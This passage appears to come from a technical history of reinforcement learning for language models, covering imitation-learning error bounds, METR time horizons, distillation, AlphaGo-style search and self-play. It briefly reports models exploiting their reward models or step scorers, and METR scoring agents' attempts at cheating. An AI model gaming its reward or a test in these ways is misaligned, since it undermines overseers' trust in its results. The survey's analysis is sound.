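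Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, studied the conditions behind such findings, as well as reports that one training example can work as well as a whole dataset and that a model can learn well from its wrong answers alone. Many of these results appeared only when the model already had a high pass@k on the task. On harder tasks, the model learned little from the unusual methods, while ordinary RL with accurate rewards still worked. This is good reason to distrust general claims about RL that rest on Qwen models and familiar mathematics problems. It also suggests that training with accurate rewards does more than bring out a habit the model already had, though the comparison does not settle whether the resulting abilities are new.

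Language models still need to learn how to explore after pretraining. In April 2025, Thomas Schmied and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 2 models on a simple task in which they repeatedly chose one of several levers with unknown average rewards. A good player tries the neglected levers before settling on one. The models reasoned correctly 87% of the time. Even when their reasoning was correct, they pulled the lever with the best rewards so far in 58% of cases and the one their reasoning recommended in only 21%. RL on the models' reasoning narrowed this gap, and a bonus for trying untested levers made them explore more, much as it had for the agents in Montezuma's Revenge.

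## Lessons from robotics: compounding error and varied training environments

Demonstrations gave the web agents of 2016 a start that random clicking could not, but roboticists already distrusted systems that only imitate. An expert driver stays in the middle of the lane, so recordings of the expert contain almost no examples of steering back from the edge. A learner that copies the recordings makes a small error and drifts towards the edge, where it has fewer examples to copy and makes a larger error.

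### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the learner's error rate in the situations the expert demonstrated, and T the number of steps in an episode. Each step brings a chance ε of a first mistake, and that mistake can spoil all the remaining steps, of which there are at most T. Over T steps, this gives

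expected extra mistakes ≤ T × ε × T = T²ε

For an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the bound is 100 mistakes, or one at every step. That is the worst case. If the learner instead gets every step wrong only after its first mistake, the chance that it has gone wrong by step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and adding this up over 100 steps gives about 37 mistakes on average.

| Steps | Mistakes if each one stands alone | Mistakes if the learner never recovers | Upper bound T²ε |
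|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 11 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |

An episode ten times as long therefore contains about 70 times as many mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem in which the same error rate leads to about 29 mistakes over 100 steps, so the quadratic growth is not just the result of a loose proof.

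Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The expert first demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the recordings. Then the learner acts, and the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The program adds these labeled situations to the dataset, trains a new policy on all of it and repeats the process. The dataset soon includes the edge of the lane, because the learner keeps driving there. Ross and colleagues report that DAgger beat earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

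The new bound is uTε, where ε is the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most mistakes that one wrong action can lead to if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert needs at most five steps to bring the car back, an error rate of 1% over 100 steps leads to at most five mistakes. But if a wrong action sends the car off a cliff, the expert can't recover, u is as large as the number of steps left, and the bound is again quadratic. DAgger therefore works only where an expert could still recover from the learner's errors.

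### LeCun's argument about text

The best-known version of this worry for language models came from Yann LeCun, who had compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on the cake and was a critic of it rather than a veteran. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes the slide. If e is the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, and errors are independent, then

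P(an answer of n tokens is correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 0.1% chance of making the answer wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and an answer of 10,000 tokens has a chance of about one in 22,000. Training can reduce the error rate, but halving it only doubles the length of answer a model can write with the same chance of being correct. LeCun concluded that models that write one token at a time were doomed.

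LeCun's formula assumes that the error rate, e, is the same at every token, whatever has happened before. This leaves out the mechanism that worried roboticists. In their account, the error rate rises when the learner enters unfamiliar situations and falls with training on those situations. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but treats its two assumptions, independent errors and no recovery, as claims about real systems that experiments can test. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

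The assumption about recovery matters a great deal. Suppose each step of a long piece of work has a 1% chance of introducing an error, and each step taken while an error is present has a 10% chance of fixing it. The probability that the work is sound at any given moment then settles at

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 91%

and stays there however long the work goes on. Without repairs, it would be 37% after 100 steps and practically zero after 1,000.

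### What measured task lengths say

The most useful evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. Its staff time skilled people on software, machine learning and security tasks, have AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve relating an agent's success rate to the time people needed. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. Task length here means human working time, which is used as a measure of difficulty. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

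In January 2026, METR (2026) published these estimates from a suite of 228 tasks.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

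A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with the sixtyfold rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The rise is evidence against LeCun's practical conclusion, since models that write one token after another now complete hours of work. It does not refute his formula, because the error rate e could have fallen by the same factor. Testing the formula's assumptions requires measuring how a single model's success rate declines as tasks get longer.

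At first, the decline in success rates on longer tasks looked much as LeCun would have expected. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) found that METR's data fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need for the task. An agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is then a half-life, and its success rate on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h), where h is that horizon. This model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon.

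Ord dropped the constant rate in 2026. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), later analyses fitted a more flexible curve:

success rate = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the scale, and κ determines how the risk changes. The risk is constant when κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on when κ is below 1. One analysis put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and near 0.37 for people. The difference between models and people grows quickly with task length.

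| Task length, as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Constant risk (κ = 1) | Model with κ = 0.6 | Person with κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that a falling risk curve cannot show that agents recover from their errors. If an agent finds some tasks easy and others hopeless, the long tasks it completes will mostly be easy ones, so the risk will seem to fall even if it is constant within every task.

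Tasks do differ in this way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six attempts at each task. If every attempt were an independent coin toss, only 3% of tasks would give six identical results. So no single e applies to everything a model writes, and whether the model knows how to do a task matters at least as much as the task's length.

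There is less evidence about recovery itself. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. But the tasks made it easy to recover. *Against the METR graph*, a generally hostile critique by Witkin, quotes METR's admission that very few of its tasks are "punishing". A programming agent can run the tests, read the error message and edit the file, so in Ross and colleagues' terms u is small. An agent that transfers money or deletes a customer's records may get no second attempt, and METR's figures provide little evidence about such work.

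The longest time horizons are the least certain. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable on this suite. In June, METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at between 11 and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts at cheating. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues extended METR's measurements to much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

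Figures from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real tasks that agents can handle. He has a good case that agents do worse on real tasks, but their success rate falls more slowly with task length than LeCun's formula implies. If the risk of error is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so 46% should have fallen to about 21%, not 35%. In March, the success rate on the shorter tasks was 23%, so the rate on the longer ones should have been 5%, but OpenAI estimated 13%. This evidence is suggestive at best, because OpenAI's researchers may give agents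 only the long tasks that agents are suited to.

None of these results contradicts Ross and Bagnell, whose argument was about training only on someone else's behaviour, whereas LeCun's was about generating text one token at a time. All the models in METR's table were trained partly on their own outputs, through RLHF or RL with verifiable rewards, so their training included their own mistakes. The table therefore doesn't show how long a task a model trained only by imitation could complete.

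### Correcting the student's own text

Developers often train a small model to imitate text written by a larger one, a method called distillation. The small model, or student, then learns in contexts that the teacher produces, and may be lost after a mistake the teacher would never make. In October 2025, Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* described a remedy and named DAgger as an inspiration. The student writes an answer, and the teacher assigns its own probability to each token the student chose. The penalty for a token is

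log π_student(token) − log π_teacher(token)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, the penalty is log 50, or 3.9. If the two probabilities are equal, the penalty is zero. The average penalty is the same KL divergence that RLHF uses to keep a policy close to its starting model, but with the teacher replacing the starting model, so programmers can adapt existing RL code by changing about one line.

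Thinking Machines gives an example in which a student model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as arithmetic and got it wrong. The highest penalties fell on the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. The final answer received almost no penalty, because it followed from what the student had already written. This is the detailed correction that Karpathy found lacking in reinforcement learning, but it requires a teacher model that is already better at the task.

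Alibaba's Qwen team had published the most striking results, for an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the teacher's text | 55.0% | Not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

The tenfold saving over reinforcement learning comes from grading every token instead of only the whole answer. Both methods train on the student's own text, so the saving is not evidence about compounding error. The relevant comparison is with further imitation. Thinking Machines started with a student that scored 60% after imitating 400,000 examples, and on-policy distillation raised its score to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. By extending a trend line, the company estimated that plain imitation would have needed about 2 million examples in all to reach 70%, and between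 9 and 30 times as much computation as distillation. Nobody ran the longer training to check this estimate.

A smaller experiment by the same company supports the roboticists' explanation more directly. Thinking Machines used ordinary imitation to fine-tune a Qwen model on that model's own answers, and the model became worse at following instructions. The data matched the model perfectly at the start, but the company suggests that each batch changed the model slightly, so the stored answers soon came from an outdated policy.

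On-policy distillation has spread quickly, but it has limits. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, presented in 2026, finds that it works only if the student and teacher reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities the student has not already encountered in training. A teacher that scores higher on tests than the student does not necessarily meet these conditions.

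Practitioners also expected models trained by imitation to do badly when a task changes. Tianzhe Chu and colleagues tested this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, the usual form of imitation. In one task, a model had to combine four playing cards to make 24. It trained with the jack, queen and king all worth 10, then was tested with them worth 11, 12 and 13. Reinforcement learning raised its success on the new version from 11.5% to 15.0%, while imitation lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task where the words for directions changed, reinforcement learning raised success from 81% to 92%, and imitation lowered it to about 1%.

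That title is too strong, though. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traced much of the failure on the card game to training data whose instructions never varied. When the instructions varied and the examples included worked reasoning, imitation matched or beat reinforcement learning. Part of the apparent weakness of imitation therefore came from a lack of variety in the training data, which roboticists had also learned to worry about.

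### OpenAI's robot hand

A policy trained in a simulator learns the simulator's errors along with the task. If simulated rubber is slightly too sticky, the policy will rely on the extra grip and drop the object in reality. Making the simulator more accurate is slow. Domain randomization instead trains the policy in thousands of simulators, each inaccurate in a different way, in the hope that it will handle the real world as one more variation.

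In 2018, OpenAI used this method to teach a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a requested orientation. Each simulated episode had its own friction, masses, joint strengths, sensor noise, colours and lighting. OpenAI trained the policy with PPO and gave it a memory, so it could use the first few movements to adjust to the current conditions. On the real hand, the median number of rotations in a row was 13 for a policy trained with these variations and zero for one trained without them.

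The researchers had chosen the ranges of variation by hand. In 2019 they automated this and moved on to a Rubik's cube. Training began in a single simulated world. From time to time the program set one property, such as the size of the cube, to the edge of its current range. It widened the range if the policy did well there and narrowed it if the policy did badly, so the worlds became more varied only as the policy improved.

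The policy accumulated 13,000 years of simulated experience. The real hand solved the cube in 60% of trials with easier scrambles and 20% with the hardest, while an ordinary algorithm chose which faces to turn. It also worked with a rubber glove on and with fingers tied together, though neither condition appeared in training. A policy trained with hand-chosen ranges made about 2 moves on the real cube before failing, while the best policy trained with automatic ranges made about 27. The second policy had trained for much longer, so the gap overstates the benefit of automation.

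OpenAI decided in October 2020 to stop this research, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*. Wojciech Zaremba, who led the team, disclosed the decision in 2021 on the Gradient Dissent podcast episode *What could make AI conscious?* He said the team had expected to get very far with reinforcement learning and data the robots generated themselves. He had come to think that pretraining provided "100X cheaper IQ points", and robotics had no equivalent of the internet's text to pretrain on. Video might work instead, but it needed far more computation, and the resulting models might be too large to control a hand in real time. He still believed in the approach and said that a robotics company would have continued. VentureBeat adds that robotics is expensive and that OpenAI was turning towards products it could sell.

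Zaremba's explanation is unusually good evidence that he had changed his mind, since he was closing his own project and had little reason to oversell the alternative. Eight of the 18 people credited on the Rubik's cube paper, including Zaremba, McGrew and Tworek, also co-wrote the 2021 paper on Codex, OpenAI's first model for writing programs. The Codex paper evaluated programs by running tests on them, a kind of automatic check later used to reward reasoning models. Tworek went on to lead work on o1.

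### Does variety produce transfer?

Developers now collect or generate thousands of training environments for language models, such as code repositories with tests, simulated shops and offices, puzzles and fake websites. Their reasoning is partly the same as for the robot hand, where designers also hoped that a policy trained on enough variations would treat a new situation as one more variation. Developers who use GRPO also select problems that the current model solves some of the time, which is similar to the automatic adjustment of difficulty in robotics.

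OpenAI trained its robot hand on many versions of one task, and nothing in that training would have helped it tie a shoelace. Environment collections for language models, however, vary the task itself, which was also the plan behind Universe. The hand's ability to handle changes in friction and lighting is therefore weak evidence that training a language model on code will improve its accounting.

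Deep RL agents needed many examples to handle even small variations. In 2019, OpenAI tested agents on 16 games with automatically generated levels, and the agents had to train on 500 to 1,000 different levels of a game before they could handle new levels of it. Pretrained models start with much more general knowledge, so they may need fewer examples, but that should be measured.

DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model contains one of the clearer tests of transfer between environments. The company generated more than 1,800 artificial environments in which a model has to use various tools to complete a task that a program can check. Reinforcement learning on these tasks alone considerably improved results on three outside benchmarks of tool use, which involved tools and situations absent from the training environments. Reinforcement learning on programming and web search alone, two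 large and related domains, did not measurably improve those results. The training did transfer, but only from artificial tool-use tasks to other tool-use tasks.

OpenAI's agents were similarly uneven on the company's own work, succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. For its November 2026 update, METR tested models on work that is harder for a program to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So far, varied environments have helped language models in roughly the same way they helped the robot hand, by extending a skill to new conditions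 near those in training. It is still unknown whether enough of these environments would produce general competence.

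## Tree search and self-play after AlphaGo

AlphaGo's builders at DeepMind worked in a single environment rather than varied ones. Looking ahead before each move and playing against itself made their program far stronger than the people it had learned from. Many of these researchers expected language models to need the same two methods to reason well.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

A Go player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, so a program that examined every possible game would have to search about 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, sequences. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) made the problem manageable with two networks. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, so the search can ignore most of them. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search can stop long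 before the end of the game.

The policy network first learned to predict human moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server, and it was right 57% of the time. The team then copied it and improved the copy with a policy gradient. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it went on to beat the original in more than 80% of games. The value network was harder to train. When it learned from complete human games, it memorized their results, and its error was 0.19 on those games but 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on one position from each, which reduced the error on new positions to 0.234.

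Monte Carlo tree search combines the two networks. Each simulation starts from the current position and moves down a tree of possible continuations, always taking the move with the highest value of

Q + cP / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, P is the probability the policy network gives it, N is the number of times the search has visited it, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1. Move A has a Q of 0.50, a P of 0.6 and nine visits, so it scores 0.56. Move B has a Q of 0.45, a P of 0.3 and one visit, so it scores 0.60 and the search picks it. If that simulation lowers B's Q to 0.40, B's score drops to 0.50 and the search goes back to A.

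When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged two estimates of its value, one from the value network and one from playing the game out with a small, fast policy. The version that used both won at least 95% of games against versions that used only one. At the end of the search, AlphaGo played the move it had visited most. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0.

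AlphaGo's search worked better with the network that imitated people than with the stronger network trained by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Reinforcement learning reduces variety in language models in much the same way.

### AlphaZero's loop

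AlphaZero, the 2017 successor, started from random weights and used no human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours, knowing only the rules. A single network produced both the move probabilities p and the value v, and training reduced this loss:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

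Here z is the result of the game, and π(a) is the share of its simulations that the search spent on move a. (The full loss also includes a small penalty on large weights.) If the network gave a move a probability of 10% but the search spent 60% of its simulations on it, training pushes the probability towards 60%. The network thus learns to choose moves without searching that it previously found only by searching. As *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains, the search makes the games slightly better than those the network has trained on, so the next round of training has better data.

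Ioannis Antonoglou, who helped build AlphaGo and AlphaZero, described search as a "policy improvement operator" in Sequoia Capital's January 2025 interview, *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*. Search takes a policy and returns a better one, which the original policy can then learn to copy. The loop keeps working as long as search improves on the network's first choice and there is a reliable way to determine who won. In Go, a program can easily determine the winner from the rules.

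### What the builders expected of language models

In June 2023, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Wired that the company's upcoming Gemini model would combine some of the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems with those of large language models. Misha Laskin, who had worked on Gemini's reward models, argued for this combination at greater length in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1. He had just founded Reflection AI with Antonoglou.

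In Sequoia Capital's *Reflection AI’s Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs*, Laskin called the combination of learning and search "the most profound idea in AI". Language models had learned from the internet but had no scalable way to plan, and he thought this was why their errors accumulated over long tasks. He pointed out that AlphaGo and Gemini were both trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, but the second stage was much more sophisticated in AlphaGo.

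Laskin also thought tree search would not help with RLHF, because reward models were too unreliable to guide it. A policy would exploit the errors in its reward model before the search could discover anything useful. With a true reward, he thought success was more or less guaranteed. Six months later, DeepSeek published a test of both claims.

### What DeepSeek tried

DeepSeek built R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its pretrained V3 model, without first training it on examples of good answers. Each prompt used a short template with instructions to reason first and then answer. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model received one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning between the right markers, but none for reasoning in any particular way.

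The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, though the first version of the report, in January 2025, gave the final figure as 71.0%. Accuracy reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. The model's reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. When DeepSeek doubled the length limit late in training, both the accuracy and the length of its answers jumped.

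R1-Zero was less pleasant to use than one would expect from its scores. It mixed Chinese with English, and it followed detailed instructions only 47% of the time on a standard test, compared with 86% for the ordinary V3 chat model. DeepSeek therefore trained the released model, R1, in several stages that included examples of readable reasoning.

Even with a true reward, DeepSeek's first attempts at the method, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, made no meaningful progress on AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The supplement to the Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), reports that V3's pretraining data contained many worked solutions, including some written by OpenAI's models that other people had put on the web. To check whether reinforcement learning depended on text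 from earlier reasoning models, DeepSeek also used it to train Qwen2-Math-7B, released before o1. That model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version its developers had tuned to follow instructions.

DeepSeek also tried scoring each reasoning step with a process reward model. Models judged steps unreliably, and the policy learned to exploit the scorer, both problems that Karpathy later described. DeepSeek also found that general reasoning has no obvious unit that counts as a step, and that human labels were too expensive to collect at scale. DeepSeek still thought such a model was good at choosing among finished answers.

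OpenAI had shown this in 2023, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Hunter Lightman and colleagues. They trained a model on 800,000 human labels for individual steps and had it choose among 1,860 attempts at each mathematics problem. It picked a correct solution 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a model that had learned only from final answers. The two findings are compatible. Choosing the best of n attempts can shift a policy by a KL divergence of no more than

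log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 6.5 for 1,860 attempts. Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling, so it has far more opportunity to find answers that the scorer overrates.

DeepSeek's attempt at tree search closely followed AlphaZero. DeepSeek had the model mark off the steps of an answer, searched through possible steps using a value model, trained both models on the answers it found, and then repeated the process. It gives two reasons why repeated rounds did not keep improving the model. First, there were so many possible continuations that the researchers had to cap how far the search could extend each point, and the search sometimes got stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. Second, the value model guided every step of the search but was hard to train.

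The number of possible continuations is the less convincing explanation, because pretraining rules out nearly all of them, much as AlphaGo's policy network ruled out most legal moves. The difficulty of estimating value probably mattered more. Half a page of reasoning is harder to judge than a Go position, which contains everything needed to tell who is ahead, because the model may correct a mistake on the next page. The Nature supplement makes the same point about critics in general, noting that a partial answer predicts the final one less well when the model revises its work more often.

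Search amplifies the errors of a poor value model. Suppose every option has a 50% chance of success, and the value model's estimates are off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the highest estimate will be about 65% among 10 options and about 82% among 1,000. Searching more options only finds larger overestimates. Laskin's warning was about rewards, but it also applies to value estimates, even though DeepSeek could check every final answer.

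DeepSeek's failed attempts are fairly weak evidence against tree search. The company published no measurements from them and warned readers not to conclude that the methods could not work.

### Where search did help

In the same month, Xinyu Guan and colleagues at Microsoft reported success with tree search in *rStar-Math*. Their models wrote each step of a solution with accompanying Python code, and the search discarded any step whose code failed to run. The researchers estimated a step's value by counting how often attempts that passed through it reached the correct answer. They did not trust these estimates as exact scores, so they used them only to pick out clearly good and clearly bad steps, and trained a model to prefer the good ones. After four rounds of this, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, had risen from 58.8% to 90.0% with search at test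 time.

DeepSeek's results make it harder to attribute *rStar-Math*'s performance to its search. DeepSeek trained the same 7-billion-parameter model that *rStar-Math* used to imitate R1's solutions. Without any search, that model scored 92.8% on MATH problems and 55.5% on AIME 2024, while *rStar-Math* reported 53.3% on AIME. Imitation needed a much stronger teacher, but *rStar-Math* also used a large model, with 236 billion parameters, to produce its first round of solutions.

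AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, provides better evidence. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every line and reports what remains to be proved. DeepMind used a language model to translate a large collection of ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, and AlphaProof practised on millions of the translated problems with a search modelled on AlphaZero's. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof solved three of the six, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, giving DeepMind's systems 28 points, one short of a gold medal. Some of the proofs took up to three days.

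| System | One move in the search | What a program can check | Source of the value estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | A legal move | Every move and the final result | Results of self-play games |
| AlphaProof | A line of formal proof | Every line and the finished proof | Its own earlier proofs and failures |
| *rStar-Math* | A step of reasoning with code | Whether the code runs, and the final answer | How often attempts through that step succeed |
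| *DeepSeek-R1* | A passage of reasoning | The final answer | A learned value model |

The successful systems could catch many bad moves during the search, and their value estimates stayed close to real outcomes. DeepSeek's search could rely only on its value model until it reached an answer. A small set of moves does not explain the difference, because search also succeeded in Lean, where a line can contain almost anything.

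A year later, in July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a language model had solved five of the six Olympiad problems in ordinary language, without a formal checker and within the contestants' time limit. Google wrote that its model explored several lines of thought in parallel, but neither company fully described its method, so some form of search may have contributed.

Tree search has improved formal proofs much as its supporters hoped, but it has turned out to be optional for ordinary text. A reasoning model can try an approach, detect a problem and go back within a single answer, which DeepSeek calls "in-context search". This resembles what AlphaGo's builders wanted, but it emerged from reinforcement learning rather than a programmed tree search.

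### Why self-play works in Go and poker

Tree search needs accurate evaluations of positions, while self-play needs a game in which practising against oneself prepares a player for everyone else. Two-player zero-sum games, in which one side wins exactly what the other loses, have this property. Each has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each option at random, a third of the time. Nobody can beat that strategy on average, so a player who has found it doesn't need to know anything about the opponent.

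Self-play can find such a strategy if both players keep learning from their mistakes. A player's regret is how much more it could have won per game by using the best single strategy throughout. Suppose that two players, A and B, have each reduced their regret to at most ε. Then

(most anyone could win against B's average play) − (least A's average play could win) ≤ 2ε

As ε approaches zero, the gap closes and A's average play becomes unbeatable. Noam Brown's poker program Libratus used a method of this kind.

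Ordinary self-play in deep RL has no such proof. A learner that only plays its latest version can cycle between strategies, as from rock to paper to scissors, and the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that it may overfit to its current self. AlphaGo trained against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself to avoid this. Antonoglou said that AlphaZero had removed the blind spots Lee Sedol exposed when he won one game of his 2016 match against AlphaGo. Tony Wang and colleagues later trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program trained in a similar way. The adversary was otherwise a weak player, so KataGo was still far from an unbeatable strategy.

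In games that reward cooperation, even a perfect equilibrium can be useless. Two cars meeting on a narrow road, for example, pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. An agent trained by self-play will settle on one side, say the left, and never have another accident in its own games. If everyone else drives on the right, it will crash every time, because it could not have learned from those games which side other people use.

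### Diplomacy and the need to stay close to people

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They write their moves in secret, and attacks usually succeed only with another player's support. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Anton Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues trained an agent entirely through self-play on a version in which players cannot exchange messages. The agent reached superhuman strength in a two-player, zero-sum variant. In the full game, it learned a style incompatible with that of agents trained on human games, and it did poorly when it played alone against six of them. The researchers concluded that self-play alone might not be enough for superhuman play in Diplomacy.

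Their next agent, Diplodocus, trained by self-play with a restraint. It maximized

expected score − λ KL(policy ‖ imitation of human play)

where λ sets how much weight human habits receive. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games.

In RLHF, the KL penalty helps keep a model from exploiting its reward model. The Diplomacy agents had an exact score and no reward model to exploit, so the same penalty instead served to keep them in situations where they could predict what other players would do. An assistant that works with people might need the penalty for both reasons.

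Losing the guarantee does not always matter in practice. Brown's Pluribus learned through self-play and beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, although no theorem guaranteed that it would. Poker players are not allowed to team up, so Pluribus had little need to learn other players' customs. Conversation is usually more like Diplomacy, where players have to cooperate and therefore need to understand each other's customs. If two copies of a model are rewarded for reaching agreement, they could develop phrases and habits that work between them but that nobody else understands.

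### Language models that set their own problems

Most recent attempts at self-play for language models avoid conversation. One copy of the model usually sets problems and another solves them. This is not a zero-sum game, because a setter that only wanted the solver to fail could simply ask impossible questions. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues dealt with this by giving the setter a reward of

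1 − (share of attempts that succeed)

unless the solver always failed or always succeeded, when the reward was zero. A problem that the solver gets right in two attempts out of eight earns the setter 0.75. The problems concerned short Python programs, such as predicting a program's output, and the team ran each program to find the right answer.

| Project (2025) | How the model practised | What decided who was right | Reported result |
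|---|---|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero* | Set and solved problems about programs | Running the program | Mathematics average up 15 points and coding average up 5, for a 7-billion-parameter model |
| *SPIRAL* | Played simple games against itself | The rules of the game | Mathematics scores up 8.6% after training on a three-card poker game |
| *R-Zero* | Set and solved mathematics problems | The solver's most common answer | Mathematics average up 6.5 points for a 4-billion-parameter model |
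| *Self-play SWE-RL* | Planted bugs in software and repaired them | The software's tests | Up 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software |

*R-Zero* trains a solver without an outside judge, treating its most common answer as correct. As the problems became harder, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, so the model was increasingly learning from its own mistakes. *Self-play SWE-RL*, from researchers at Meta, relied on tests instead, and it beat training on tasks based on human-written bug reports.

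The poker result is the most surprising and calls for the most caution. *SPIRAL* used a Qwen model, and Rulin Shao's team had raised another Qwen model's mathematics scores with random rewards. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from strengthening behavior the model had already learned. All four projects also began with pretrained models of modest size, so it is unclear whether the gains would continue with larger models or much longer training.

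Self-play is promising for language models, but it is still unclear how well it will work. These projects generate their own practice problems, much as AlphaZero generated its own games, but they have no equivalent of the unbeatable strategy that AlphaZero could aim for. Getting better at self-generated problems is useful only if they resemble the problems people need solved.

### Thinking longer instead of training a larger model

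Brown's experience in poker transferred more directly. In 2015 his program Claudico lost to four professionals. It had computed its strategy over months beforehand and acted almost instantly during play, while the professionals stopped to think about difficult hands. His next program, Libratus, did extra computation during the hand to work out its play, and in 2017 it beat four professionals convincingly over 120,000 hands. In a 2024 talk, Brown said that giving a poker program 20 seconds to compute had improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

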